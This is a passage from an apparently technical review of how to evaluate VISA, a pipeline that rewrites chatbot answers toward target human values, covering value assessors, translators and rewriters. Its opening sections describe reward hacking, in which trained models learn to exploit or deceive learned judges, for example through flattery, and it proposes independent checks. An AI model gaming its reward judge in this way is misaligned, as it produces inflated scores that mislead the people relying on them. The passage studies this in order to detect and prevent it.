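During training, VISA's assessor both helps set the target and scores the rewrites. If it scores flattery as benevolence and the rewriter learns to flatter, testing the results with the same assessor will show an improvement.

Experiments on other tasks show that a judge's errors can pass to the model trained on its scores. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school mathematics with GRPO, the method VISA also uses. The reward came from a frozen judge model that saw each solution but not the correct answer. In one pairing, the judge's acceptance of answers to new problems rose from 68% to 100%, while the share of correct answers fell from 33% to 9%. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, accuracy ended at 32%, so the decline came from the judge. With a stronger judge, acceptance rose from 47% to 58%,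 and accuracy stayed at 33%.

A better judge therefore helps, but accuracy on a fixed test doesn't reliably show that a judge is safe to use as a reward. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, compared a judge with the less accurate model it was built from. On hard problems, models in training exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in one of three. The rate at which the model already produced a given kind of bad answer, multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepted it, predicted exploitation.

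Lyu and colleagues had to add the bad answers to the models' earlier training, because the models almost never produced them unprompted. VISA's rewriter may not require this step, because its prompt already asks for value-laden adjectives. If the assessor overrates those adjectives, the rewriter's outputs will receive inflated scores from the start.

Chen and colleagues computed VISA's test scores by extracting a value vector from each rewrite and comparing it with the target, but they don't say which model they used to do this. They name GPT-4o as the judge only for a separate test of how fine-tuning shifts a model's values. If they used VISA's own assessor, the scores can't rule out exploitation. If they used GPT-4o, the check was only partly independent, because VISA's assessor learned its scoring from GPT-4o and may have inherited its mistakes.

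The results give mild reason to think that VISA's rewriter didn't find a major loophole in the assessor. Its average cosine was 0.71, compared with 0.67 before training, and exploiting such a loophole would probably have raised the score much more. The consistency reward also limits the possible tricks, because a text stuffed with irrelevant praise should follow less closely from the original. But consistency rose from 0.23 to 0.87, and Chen and colleagues don't say whether the entailment model that scored the tests also supplied the reward, so an independent check is more urgent for consistency than for the cosine score.

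Keeping one evaluator out of training, as *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does, is the obvious precaution, but it can fail. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a large model to label data for smaller judges, trained other models against those judges, and then had the large model evaluate the results. When the judges gave a score directly, the trained models eventually got near-perfect scores from the training judge but worse ones from the large model. When the judges reasoned before scoring, the large model's scores rose too. But when Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that one of the models had learned to write texts that deceived the training judge, the large model, and GPT-4.1, which was the judge on a separate benchmark.

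Chang and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring properties such as reading difficulty and length with fixed formulas, so a poor result can't come from a learned judge's errors. No formula measures benevolence, so a test of value steering needs human readers at some point.

### Can the rewriter learn to compensate?

The derivation assumes that the rewriter follows whatever target it receives. But a rewriter trained on imperfect targets may learn to compensate for their errors. VISA's rewriter trains on targets from the actual translator and assessor, so it adapts to their mistakes during training.

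There is good evidence that training a part inside its pipeline helps. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *In-the-Flow Agentic System Optimization for Effective Planning and Tool Use*, studied a system with a planner, an executor, a verifier and a part that writes the final answer. Training only the planner, while the whole system ran, raised accuracy by an average of 17.2 points. Replacing the planner with the much stronger GPT-4o raised it by only 5.8 points. Training the original planner separately, to imitate GPT-4o's records, lowered it by 19.0 points.

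However, the reward in that system depended on whether the final answer matched a known correct one. VISA's reward compares the rewrite with the target, so if the translator sets the target for security too high, the rewriter gets a higher reward for expressing too much of it. The rewriter can't detect the mistake by checking the instruction, which isn't part of its input. The consistency reward may give some protection, since it lowers the rewriter's score when a mistaken target requires invented content, but it lowers the score only slightly when the target requires just a change of tone.

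To correct such mistakes, training would need a reward from outside the pipeline, such as people's judgement of whether the final answer did what they asked. Chen and colleagues leave joint training of the whole pipeline to future work. *Optimas* (2025) explains that this is difficult because engineers can't pass a correction backwards through such a system mathematically, as they can within one neural network, and because running the whole system for every attempt takes a lot of computation. It therefore gives each part a local reward that estimates the part's contribution to the final result. *ADOPT* (2025) doesn't change the models but adjusts the prompts of all the steps together. This improved final results on five datasets.

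Joint training can also make a modular pipeline's scores useless for inspection and its parts harder to reuse, even as the pipeline's performance improves. If the assessor and the rewriter change together, a security score of 0.5 may come to mean whatever makes that rewriter work, rather than what readers mean by moderate support for security. Keeping the assessor frozen and regularly checking it against human ratings would reduce that risk. Retraining it on fresh human feedback is another option, but according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeatedly retraining reward models slows the growth of exploitation with diminishing returns.

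### Finding the faulty part

When a rewritten answer is wrong, an engineer needs a record of every step: the instruction, the assessor's scores for the original, the value shift, their sum before and after clipping, the rewrite, and the scores for the rewrite. The sum before clipping is easy to leave out, but it shows the failure in the security example, where clipping reduced 1.4 to 1.

A log shows what each part did, but not which mistakes affected the final answer. To find out, an engineer can replace one part's output with a version that a person has corrected, rerun the later parts, and see whether the answer improves. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, developed this method on a system that writes captions for photographs. The first part listed the objects and activities in a picture, the second composed possible captions, and the third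 chose the best. Paid workers corrected each part's output in turn and rated the captions before and after. Ratings improved by 18% when they corrected the first part, 3% for the second and 27% for the third. The system's designers had wrongly assumed that improving the first part would help more than improving the last.

For a pipeline like VISA, the substitutions would be:

| Output that a person replaces | What to rerun | Result that points to a fault |
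|---|---|---|
| Scores of the original answer | Target and rewriter | A better answer suggests that the assessor misread the original |
| Value shift | Target and rewriter | A better answer suggests that the translator misread the request |
| Both of these | Rewriter | An answer that is still poor suggests a fault in the rewriter |
| The rewritten answer | Assessor | A score that differs from readers' scores suggests a fault in the assessor |

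People, or at least a model that took no part in training, should judge the final answers. The rewriter samples its text, so the engineer should also run each version several times. Otherwise, a chance improvement in one run may look like a repair.

Correcting one part's output can make the final result worse. In one of Nushi and colleagues' examples, the first part wrongly listed a computer for a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. After workers corrected the list, the caption got worse, because the second part rated a bear in glasses as unlikely and described a person instead. *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription* (2026) attributes similar hazards in language-model pipelines to parts that have adapted to one another.

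The derivation predicts the same problem for VISA. Suppose the assessor overrates security by 0.4 everywhere. Normally this error cancels out, but if a person corrects only the original answer's score, the target drops by 0.4 while the rewriter still uses the assessor's inflated scale. The new answer then falls 0.4 short, and the engineer may conclude that the assessor was right. To avoid this, the engineer can compare the assessor's scores with human scores on a sample of rewrites, estimate the bias, and add it to the human scores before substituting them.

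A substitution that changes nothing is also hard to interpret. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026) records such results as "unresolved", because a later part may not be using its input. If VISA's rewriter is barely affected by the strength of the target, as its cosine reward permits, correcting a value shift from +0.5 to +1 may make no visible difference even though the translator was wrong. The engineer would then also have to replace the rewriter's output, by having a person write one answer for each target, and check whether readers can tell the two answers apart.

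## Tests of value assessors on their own

A pipeline like VISA sets its targets from the assessor's scores, and random errors in those scores affect the result twice. Several groups have compared value assessors with human readers, though mostly for other purposes, such as profiling language models or sorting social media feeds.

For each value, an assessor has to judge correctly whether the text bears on it (presence), whether the text supports or opposes it (direction) and how strongly (strength). Most tests cover only one or two of these judgements.

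### Presence

Automatic scorers can disagree about whether an answer expresses any value. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) applied five scoring methods to the same answers, which language models had written in response to dilemmas. One method, which uses a language model called ValueLlama to judge whether individual statements support or oppose a value, found no values in 46.9% of the answers. Another, FULCRA, which predicts scores for all ten Schwartz values from the whole text, found at least one value in 97.1% of the answers and several in 95.7%.

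ValueLlama's all-zero scores and FULCRA's near-ties could both cause problems in a pipeline. Chetvergov and colleagues examined eight answers that ValueLlama had scored as all zeros and another method had scored highly, and every one explicitly stated a value. They chose these answers because the two methods disagreed, so the result isn't an error rate, but it shows that an answer with all-zero scores can still express values. FULCRA's two highest scores were typically almost tied, with a median gap of 0.00024, so its vectors rarely show which value matters most.

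People disagree about presence too. Three annotators read each of 200 answers and marked every value as absent, supported, opposed, or mentioned without a clear direction. They agreed on presence 73.8% of the time, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. The usual correction is κ (kappa):

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement to expect if the annotators had used each label as often as they did, but at random. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Here it was 0.415, which implies that p_e was about 0.55. With only two labels, present and absent, random labelling already produces a lot of agreement.

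FULCRA nevertheless came closest to the annotators' majority view. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed values and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.806, compared with 0.329 for ValueLlama. The comparison isn't quite fair, because FULCRA's figure covers only 91 of the 200 answers and ValueLlama looks for support or opposition rather than presence. But FULCRA may be more selective than it seems. Judging by their agreement figures, the annotators probably marked about a third of the ten values as present in a typical answer, which is close to FULCRA's average of 3.5.

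Agreement on presence can be higher. Two annotators who labelled texts for Rakshit and colleagues reached a κ of 0.748.

### Direction

Rakshit and colleagues' assessor identifies values and labels their direction in separate steps. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, lists the values in the text, and GPT-4.1 then labels each one as encouraged (+1), discouraged (−1) or discussed neutrally (0). This distinguishes absent values from neutral ones, but if the first model misses a value, the second cannot label it. On 240 examples, the assessor's labels agreed with human labels at a κ of about 0.62, below the 0.808 that two people reached using the same categories.

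That single figure covers both steps, so it doesn't show how many of the mistakes were reversals. This matters in a pipeline because, on VISA's scale, missing strong support for a value is an error of 1, while mistaking it for strong opposition is an error of 2. Ordinary κ counts each as one disagreement.

Judging whether a text supports or opposes a value seems easier for people than judging whether the value is present. In the annotations that Chetvergov and colleagues collected, κ fell only from 0.415 to 0.403 when direction counted as well as presence, and for Rakshit and colleagues' annotators it was higher with direction than without. People who agree that a text is about tradition usually agree on which side it takes. This may be partly because chatbot responses mostly support the values they mention, so annotators see few difficult cases. VISA's training data also contains few texts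 that oppose a value.

### Confusing one value with another

An assessor can also detect that a text expresses a value but name the wrong one. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* measured this by having models pick the main value in each of 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's ten values. Two other models had supplied the reference labels, and the test used only texts on which those two agreed. Two people then labelled every text independently. At least one chose the reference label for 95.0% of the texts, and both did for 61.1%.

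Across 20 models, the first choice matched the reference label 68.3% of the time, and the label was among the top three choices 89.2% of the time. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, had a first-choice accuracy of 85.9%. Restricting the test to texts where both people who checked the label confirmed it raised overall first-choice accuracy only to 70.6%, so bad reference labels don't explain most of the errors.

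Most of the common errors were between values with similar motives. Neighbours on Schwartz's circle accounted for 50.9% of the errors, about twice the share expected from the models' general fondness for certain labels. Many of the confusions ran mainly in one direction:

| Reference value | Value the models named | How often | Reverse error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
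| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |

The researchers read 62 texts that many models got wrong in the same way. Models tended to treat concern for everyone as kindness toward particular people, following a rule as seeking the safety it brings, and keeping an inherited custom as obedience. They also tended to treat protective control as a wish to dominate, and so to label security as power.

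Such errors could train a rewriter to make the wrong changes. Suppose a user wants more universalism, and the rewriter adds a sentence about equal access to libraries. If the assessor credits the sentence to benevolence, the rewriter gets less reward even though it did what the user asked. The assessor's bias won't cancel out, because it affects the new sentence and not the original text.

An engineer who replaces one assessor with another can't assume that the new one will make the same errors, even if its overall accuracy is similar. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence. SOLAR-10.7B labelled 71% of the hedonism texts as stimulation, while Granite-3.3-8B labelled 66% of the stimulation texts as hedonism.

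The test is in some ways harder than a pipeline's task. The models saw only the names of the values, whereas the human annotators had definitions and examples. The models also had to choose a single label, while an assessor that gives ten scores could rate two neighbouring values highly. But the test texts were probably easier to label than ordinary text, because they were the highest-scoring of those on which the two labelling models had agreed, which was only about a third of the texts both had examined.

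### Strength: rating or ranking

The obvious way to measure strength is to ask a model for a number. Kim and colleagues found that different models gave very different numbers for the same text, although they largely agreed on which of two texts supported a value more. Their evaluator therefore asks a model only to put texts in order, and works out the numbers from the order. It has five steps:

1. For each value, build a collection of up to 10,000 short texts with known strengths from −10 to +10. These strengths come from language models' comparisons of the texts, two at a time. If at least two of seven models find a strength implausible, people review it.
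2. Pick five reference texts from different parts of the scale.
3. Have a judge model order these five texts and the new answer, from most supportive of the value to most opposed.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are three rankings.
5. Find the strength that makes these rankings most probable, then calibrate it and keep it within the range of the reference texts.

The fifth step uses the Plackett–Luce model, which gives the probability of a ranking π of *k* texts with strengths θ:

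P(π | θ) = ∏ⱼ₌₁ᵏ [ exp(θ_πⱼ) / Σₗ₌ⱼᵏ exp(θ_πₗ) ].

Here πⱼ is the text in position *j*. The model fills the ranking from the top. A text's chance of being placed next is the exponential of its strength divided by the sum of the exponentials for all the texts not yet ranked.

Suppose the reference texts have strengths of +8, +4, 0, −4 and −8, and the judge places the answer third, between +4 and 0. If the answer's strength were +2, the probability of this exact ranking would be 0.72. If it were +6, the probability would be only 0.10, because the answer would usually come ahead of the +4 text. When all three rankings place the answer third, the most probable strength is about +2.0. But if one of them places it fourth, just below the 0 text, the estimate drops to about +0.6. (The example reuses the same reference texts and leaves out the final calibration.)

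Without the limits in the fifth step, an answer that comes first in every ranking would get an infinite score, because a higher strength always makes those rankings more probable. The limits also prevent the evaluator from distinguishing an answer slightly stronger than every reference text from one that is far stronger.

Kim and colleagues tested rating and ranking with several models on 10,000 texts per Schwartz value. They also compared the results with labels in ValueNet, an existing dataset of texts and values:

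| Measure | Rating | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Mean variance between models | 12.6 | 2.1 |
| Mean gap between a text's highest and lowest scores | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| Sign flips between models | 48% | 29% |
| Mean change after rewording the prompt | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Correct direction | 82.5% | 86.8% |
| Correct order of two texts | 77.4% | 84.2% |

Ranking does better on every measure, but the drop in variance may exaggerate its advantage. A method that gives scores closer to zero will have a lower variance even if it is no more accurate, and Kim and colleagues scale their strengths in a way that keeps most texts away from the extremes. The improvements in the last two rows, of 4.3 and 6.8 percentage points, are more convincing because shrinking all the scores toward zero wouldn't change their signs or their order. Even with ranking, the models disagreed about the sign for 29% of texts.

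Some of these disagreements may involve texts that score close to zero. Kim and colleagues subtract the collection's average when they set the scale, so zero is the strength of an average reference text. It means "neutral" only if supporting and opposing texts balance, which they tried to ensure. They also fit each value separately and warn that strengths are not comparable across values, so a score of +4 on both security and tradition doesn't mean that an answer supports them equally. VISA's cosine compares the proportions between values, so an engineer who put this evaluator into VISA would first have to put all ten values on a common scale.

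Kim and colleagues also collected 2,000 strength ratings and 1,500 ranking judgements from 25 people. The strengths in their collection differed from the human ratings by an average of 1.4 points on the 20-point scale. Four models that rated the texts directly were off by 2.1 to 4.2 points. When people compared two texts, their choice matched the order of the strengths 85.3% of the time. The average gap between the two strengths was 6.44 when the choice matched the order and 2.80 when it didn't, according to the results table (the accompanying text swaps the figures), so most of the mismatches probably involved texts of similar strength. In another task, people sorted texts into six levels of strength. The evaluator chose the same level 60.8% of the time and was within one level 86.7% of the time.

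These results favour ranking, but the collection is mostly short statements such as "reporting a cheater in college". A chatbot's answer can be several paragraphs long and support a value in one paragraph but undermine it in the next. Kim and colleagues also give no figure for how well the 25 people agreed with each other, so it is hard to tell how close 85.3% is to the best possible result.

### Can direct ratings be good enough?

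Direct ratings look better in other tests. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o score 4,562 posts on 19 values from 0 to 6. At least four people had already rated each post. GPT-4o's scores differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points, while an individual rater's scores differed from the average of the other raters by 1.07. People were closer to the average than GPT-4o on only three values: stimulation, hedonism and achievement.

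This shows that GPT-4o predicts the average reader slightly better than another reader does, which is a modest standard. Individual ratings include personal quirks, which a model can avoid by staying near typical scores. The comparison also favours GPT-4o a little, because its benchmark averages all the annotators, while each person's benchmark leaves out one annotator and is noisier. The scale gives 0 both to posts that ignore a value and to posts that contradict it, so the test doesn't show whether GPT-4o can tell these apart.

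In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to score answers separately for how closely they matched a value, from 1 to 6, and for whether they criticised or defended it, from −2 to +2. They compared scores from GPT-4o, a second model and three undergraduates, and every pair had a correlation between 0.735 and 0.804. GPT-4o's scores matched the students' about as well as the students' scores matched each other. The questions set two values against each other, such as security against self-direction in a debate over surveillance. The answers therefore took sides openly, which probably made them easier to score than everyday advice.

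Agreement was lower for everyday advice. Poole and Jahanbakhsh asked 51 people to read ten answers each and rate six values per answer from 1 to 6. The resulting 3,060 ratings had a correlation of 0.48 with those of GPT-4o-mini. Participants also gave an average rating of about 3.2 to values that an automatic classifier had marked as irrelevant to the dilemma. They may have noticed values that the classifier missed, or they may have used the middle of the scale when unsure.

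The instability that Kim and colleagues found doesn't rule out direct rating in a pipeline. Much of it is disagreement between models, and a pipeline normally uses only one assessor. If that assessor rates everything two points higher than another model would, the difference cancels when a user asks for a change. Sensitivity to prompt wording is also harmless if the prompt never changes, though it suggests the exact numbers are somewhat arbitrary.

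### Why the figures can't be ranked

It is tempting to line these results up and pick the best assessor, but each test used a different task and a different standard:

| Test | Task | Standard | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chetvergov and colleagues, FULCRA | Presence of ten values | Majority of three people | F1 0.806 |
| Rakshit and colleagues | Presence and direction | Human annotations | κ ≈ 0.62 |
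| *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* | One main value | Label that two models agreed on | 68.3% correct |
| Kim and colleagues | Order of two texts | Human choices | 85.3% the same |
| Jahanbakhsh and colleagues | Strength from 0 to 6 | Average of at least four people | Mean error 0.95 |
| Zhang and colleagues (2026) | Strength from 1 to 6 | Individual people | Correlation 0.735 to 0.804 |
| Poole and Jahanbakhsh | Strength from 1 to 6 | Individual people | Correlation 0.48 |

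Even the same agreement statistic can mislead when compared across tasks. Annotators who marked whether a value was present agreed 73.8% of the time, with a κ of 0.415. Those who picked the main value of the Russian texts agreed less often, 62.4% of the time, but had a higher κ of 0.582. κ corrects for chance agreement, which was about 10% for the second group because they chose among ten labels used about equally often.

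An assessor's correlation with human ratings depends on the choice of texts. If half the texts strongly support security and half strongly oppose it, almost any assessor will have a high correlation. If all the texts support security mildly, the correlation will be lower, even if the assessor's typical error is the same. A rewriter mostly makes small changes to a single answer, so the texts it produces are closer to the second set.

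An assessor's measured accuracy also depends on which human ratings it is compared with. Suppose two readers' ratings correlate at 0.5 with each other, and an assessor's correlate at 0.48 with a single reader's. If the readers' quirks are independent, the assessor's correlation with the average of very many readers would be 0.48 / √0.5, or about 0.68, because averaging removes noise from the human ratings. The lower figure may be more relevant for a pipeline that serves one user, because the assessor should match that user's reading.

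### Good averages, poor single scores

Researchers who profile a language model average scores over hundreds or thousands of its answers. If each score has a bias *b* and independent noise with standard deviation *s*, the average of *n* scores has the same bias *b*, but its noise shrinks to *s*/√*n*. With *s* = 0.25 and 100 answers, the noise in the average is 0.025. A pipeline has one answer to correct, so the noise in its score is the full 0.25.

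The models chose the wrong main value for nearly a third of the Russian texts, but some of these mistakes cancelled out in the overall shares. When the researchers grouped the ten values into four broad categories, the share of self-enhancement barely changed, from 19.95% to 19.81%. Self-transcendence fell by 1.8 points and conservation by 3.0, so openness to change must have gained about five. Mistakes that mostly run in one direction don't cancel out. Universalism made up 10% of the reference labels but only 5.8% of the models' choices, because the models labelled so many of those texts as benevolence.

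Scoring methods can also agree on how models rank while disagreeing on individual answers. Chetvergov and colleagues ranked 17 model configurations by how consistently they expressed values, and changing the scoring method hardly affected the order, with rank correlations of at least 0.966. But on individual answers, ValueLlama and a classifier that read the text sentence by sentence picked the same leading value only 31.3% of the time. The rankings were similar partly because they all included the same measure of the models' choices. Chetvergov and colleagues warn against taking agreement between averages as evidence that single scores are valid.

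Tests of averages can favour the wrong assessor for a pipeline, because averaging reduces noise but not constant bias, while requesting a change cancels constant bias but not noise. In a better test, researchers could show people an answer and its rewrite, ask how much each value had moved, and compare their judgements with the difference between the assessor's two scores. Kim and colleagues' comparisons of two texts come closest, but those texts were unrelated statements, often far apart in strength. Two versions of one answer are likely to be much closer, and Kim and colleagues' strength estimates tended to disagree with people's choices on close pairs.

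VISA's own assessor needs such a test because the results for GPT-4o don't automatically apply to it. It is a smaller model trained on GPT-4o's labels, so it can combine GPT-4o's errors with new ones from training. If GPT-4o's noise were 0.20 and training added independent noise of 0.15, the total would be √(0.20² + 0.15²) = 0.25. Checking the smaller model against GPT-4o's labels on new texts would reveal only the 0.15. Finding the rest would require human ratings, including ratings of the ambiguous answers that Chen and colleagues filtered out of their data. VISA's average cosine of 0.71 can't replace this check because it compares finished rewrites with targets, so it reflects both the rewriter's errors and any errors in the scoring.

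## Tests of turning instructions into value changes and of rewriting

Even with a perfect assessor, a pipeline can fail because the translator specifies the wrong change or because the rewriter doesn't make the right one. Testing the translator and rewriter separately can distinguish these failures.

### What a test of the translator requires

A translator test needs instructions that the translator never saw in training, each paired with an original answer and an agreed value shift. The shifts should come from people, who could look at several versions of the answer, from slightly to drastically changed, and choose the one that best follows the instruction. Readers could then score that version and the original, and the difference would be the agreed shift. This would be easier than asking people for ten numbers, which would probably give noisy results because few people know what +0.5 on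 conformity looks like. Several people should judge each case, since their disagreement limits how well any translator can do.

A single average error over ten values would be misleading, because most instructions concern only a few of them. In VISA's data, paired answers have the same score on a given value more than half the time. If the shifts used to train the translator came from those pairs, always predicting no change would be exactly right for most scores. A useful test would report separately whether the translator identifies the values the user meant, gets their direction right, gives "much more" a larger shift than "slightly more", and leaves the other values unchanged.

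Chen and colleagues report no such test for VISA's translator. Their tests of the rewriter start from target vectors and bypass the translator, so its quality would have little effect on those results.

### How much is "slightly"?

Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, tested how Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, turns words of degree into amounts. The model had to divide working time among three tasks, and Tabach varied one word in the request that architects spend "slightly more time on innovation". Ten words, from "slightly" to "drastically", produced only five different median answers. The model allocated a median of 50% of working time to innovation for "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly", 45% for "moderately", and 70% for the two strongest words. Stronger words generally led to larger allocations, with a rank correlation of 0.845, but Tabach assumed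 the ranking of the words' strength without checking it against people's judgements.

In a second experiment, the prompt also stated innovation's current share. When that share was 0% or 5%, the model set the new share about 40 points higher for strong words than for weak ones. At 50% the gap was 5 points, and at 75% the median answer was 80% for all ten words. At 89% the model left the share unchanged in 121 of 300 runs. It always changed the share for the weaker words but never did for several of the strong ones.

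Tabach also found that the starting share explained about ten times as much of the variation in the answers as the word did. This comparison overstates the problem, because a model that always added 5 points for "slightly" and 20 for "drastically" would also give answers that depended mostly on the starting share. The vanishing gap is better evidence, since at 75% the model could still have added up to 25 points.

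It is sensible for VISA's translator to depend somewhat on the starting point. But chatbot answers already score above zero on most values, so if the translator behaved like Haiku, "slightly more" and "much more" would often produce the same shift. It may not behave like Haiku, since it learned from examples of value shifts and the Haiku experiment used shares of working time instead of values. The experiment is a reason to test the translator, but it doesn't estimate the translator's error.

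Users could also correct the numbers themselves. In *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe that people resort to phrases like "not that concise" when they want a subtle adjustment. Their system turns such phrases into sliders and other controls. In a study with 12 people, it helped them match target preferences more precisely than prompting alone. A pipeline could similarly show its value shift as sliders. The sliders should set the shift rather than the final target, because a constant bias in the assessor cancels only when the user requests a change.

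### Three ways to measure a rewriter's error

Researchers can test the rewriter alone by supplying correct targets by hand. Readers score the original answer, and the researchers add a chosen shift to those scores to get the target. Other readers, who don't know the target, score the rewrite. The distance between their scores and the target measures the rewriter's error, but it doesn't distinguish a rewrite that makes too little of the requested change from one that changes a value the request didn't mention.

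Chang and colleagues use measures that separate these two errors. Let z₀ be the original's scores, z* the target and ẑ the rewrite's scores. The requested movement is r = z* − z₀, the actual movement is m = ẑ − z₀, and the remaining error is e = z* − ẑ. Splitting e into a part e∥ along the direction of r and a part e⊥ at right angles to it gives

steering error = ‖e‖,

miscalibration = ‖e∥‖ / ‖r‖,

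orthogonality = ‖e⊥‖ / ‖m‖.

All three measures are zero for a perfect rewrite. Miscalibration is the shortfall or excess as a fraction of the requested change. Orthogonality measures side effects as the sine of the angle between the actual movement and the requested one.

Suppose a text scores 0.4 on reading difficulty and 0.5 on formality, and the user wants difficulty at 0.8 with no change in formality. The rewrite scores 0.7 and 0.9. The requested change is r = (0.4, 0), the actual change is m = (0.3, 0.4), and the difference is e = r − m = (0.1, −0.4). The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.41, the miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25, and the orthogonality is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The rewrite raised difficulty by 0.3, three quarters of the requested change, but it also raised formality by 0.4.

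VISA's cosine reward would not detect this, because it compares the rewrite's scores with the target's regardless of the original's scores. The reward would be 0.94 for both this rewrite and an unchanged copy of the original.

### Side effects in ordinary rewriting

Chang and colleagues used their fixed formulas to measure reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length, none of which is a value.

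The main test used 64 texts from news articles, Reddit posts, novels and television recaps, with 32 goals for each, or 2,048 requests. Each goal changed three of the four properties. Chang and colleagues spread the goals evenly, so that a rare combination such as "more formal but shorter" counted as much as a common one. On a scale from 0 to 1, "slightly" meant a change of less than 0.2 and "much" a change of more than 0.5. They scored results in the same bands, so a change of 0.3 scored the same as one of 0.4. But the prompts didn't define "slightly" or "much", so the models had to do part of the translation from instructions to value changes as well as the rewriting.

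Larger models were better at judging how much to change but not much better at avoiding side effects. Median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights to 0.455 for the 70-billion-weight version. The best median orthogonality was 0.718, from Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights, which means moving about 46 degrees away from the requested direction. That model's median steering error was 0.452, compared with 0.770 for randomly chosen results. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

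Some side effects came from properties that usually go together. When asked for more difficult text with no mention of formality, Llama 3.3 tended to make the text more formal too. Its median steering error was 0.404 when a request changed difficulty and formality in the same direction, and 0.535 when it changed them in opposite directions.

Better prompts helped only a little. Chang and colleagues tried telling the smaller Llama 3.1 to explain its edits first, suggesting specific edits, giving amounts on a scale from 1 to 10, and ordering it to change nothing else. Suggesting edits and dropping that order cut median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444, but orthogonality stayed high. The numerical scale had little effect, which suggests that replacing "slightly" with a number isn't enough to make a pipeline's rewriter accurate.

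Repeated attempts worked better. When Chang and colleagues took the best of four attempts by the smaller Llama 3.1, its median steering error was 0.404, lower than GPT-4.1's 0.429 from one attempt. They tried up to 128 attempts, but each doubling reduced the error by at most 0.031. The model could evidently write accurate versions but seldom did. Choosing among attempts also requires a reliable score, because picking the best of 128 in a value pipeline would favour texts that the assessor scores incorrectly.

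### Training a rewriter to hit the target

Chang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to make accurate rewrites more common. They trained the smaller Llama 3.1 on 3,072 requests to change either reading difficulty or formality while leaving the other alone, and tested it on 1,024 requests about new texts. They also tried rewarding the model for only one component of the error. These are the averages:

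| Version of the model | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Untrained, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training on the full steering error reduced that error from 0.300 to 0.119, well below the best of 128 untrained attempts, but side effects didn't decline. However, the untrained model returned the source text unchanged for 13.2% of the requests, while the trained model never did. A copy has a miscalibration of 1 but no side effects, so the copies lowered the untrained model's average orthogonality, the measure of side effects. Without them, that average would be about 0.17, slightly above the trained model's 0.16.

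The last two rows of the table show why a reward needs to cover both side effects and miscalibration. A model rewarded only for avoiding side effects had worse miscalibration than a program that copies every text.

Chang and colleagues also report that training made the two properties easier to control independently, but the gap between same-direction and opposite-direction requests narrowed mostly because results for same-direction requests got worse. Before training, average orthogonality (lower is better) was 0.216 for requests to change the properties in the same direction and 0.330 for requests to change them in opposite directions, a difference of 0.114. After training, the averages were 0.322 and 0.317, a difference of 0.005.

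A readability formula gives an exact score, but that score can differ from a reader's judgment. When asked for a much more informal news story, the trained model produced text full of "like", "totally" and "you know". Average sentence length rose from 23 to 33 words, so the story scored as harder to read, though many readers would probably find it easier.

Repeating the experiment with values would require much better measurement than one pass of an assessor. Suppose a perfect rewriter raises one of ten values by 0.5 and leaves the other nine unchanged, while the assessor's scores have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. Every measured change includes the errors of two scores, one from before the rewrite and one from after. Together, the nine false changes are nearly as large as the real one, and the measured orthogonality is about 0.63 even though there are no side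 effects. Averaging 16 independent scores of each text would lower the measured orthogonality to about 0.2.

The tendency to change related properties together is more likely than the exact figures to carry over to values, because neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle have similar motives. However, some combinations of values may be impossible for any writer to achieve, so not every side effect would be a failure of the rewriter.

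### Asking for a value at a chosen strength

Kim and colleagues tested steering on values themselves, but they had models write new answers rather than rewrite existing ones. They gave ten models 500 questions and told them to answer as a person who strongly rejects, slightly rejects, slightly values or strongly values something. The 32 values included twelve from Schwartz's theory, along with moral foundations, duties and rights. Their ranking evaluator scored each answer from −10 to +10, and they subtracted the score of the same model's unsteered answer.

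Grok-4, Gemma-3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 moved the most in both directions, though Gemma-3 was also the judge, which may have helped its results. Claude 4 Sonnet and Phi-4 resisted negative targets, especially for benevolence and universalism. When asked to play a person who rejects the well-being of those close to them and has to choose between a charity and a luxury, Claude declined, while Phi-4 suggested splitting the money. A compromise like Phi-4's is harder for an engineer to spot than a refusal because it looks like an ordinary answer.

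The values also differed in how far they moved. Hedonism and most of the rights rose when the target was positive but were hard to lower. Security mostly moved down, because unsteered answers already scored high on it. Conformity barely moved in either direction.

Conformity was easier to reduce when the prompt didn't name it. In a further experiment, Kim and colleagues steered four values indirectly by naming two narrower or related values instead:

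| Value | Values named instead | Negative target: direct / indirect | Positive target: direct / indirect |
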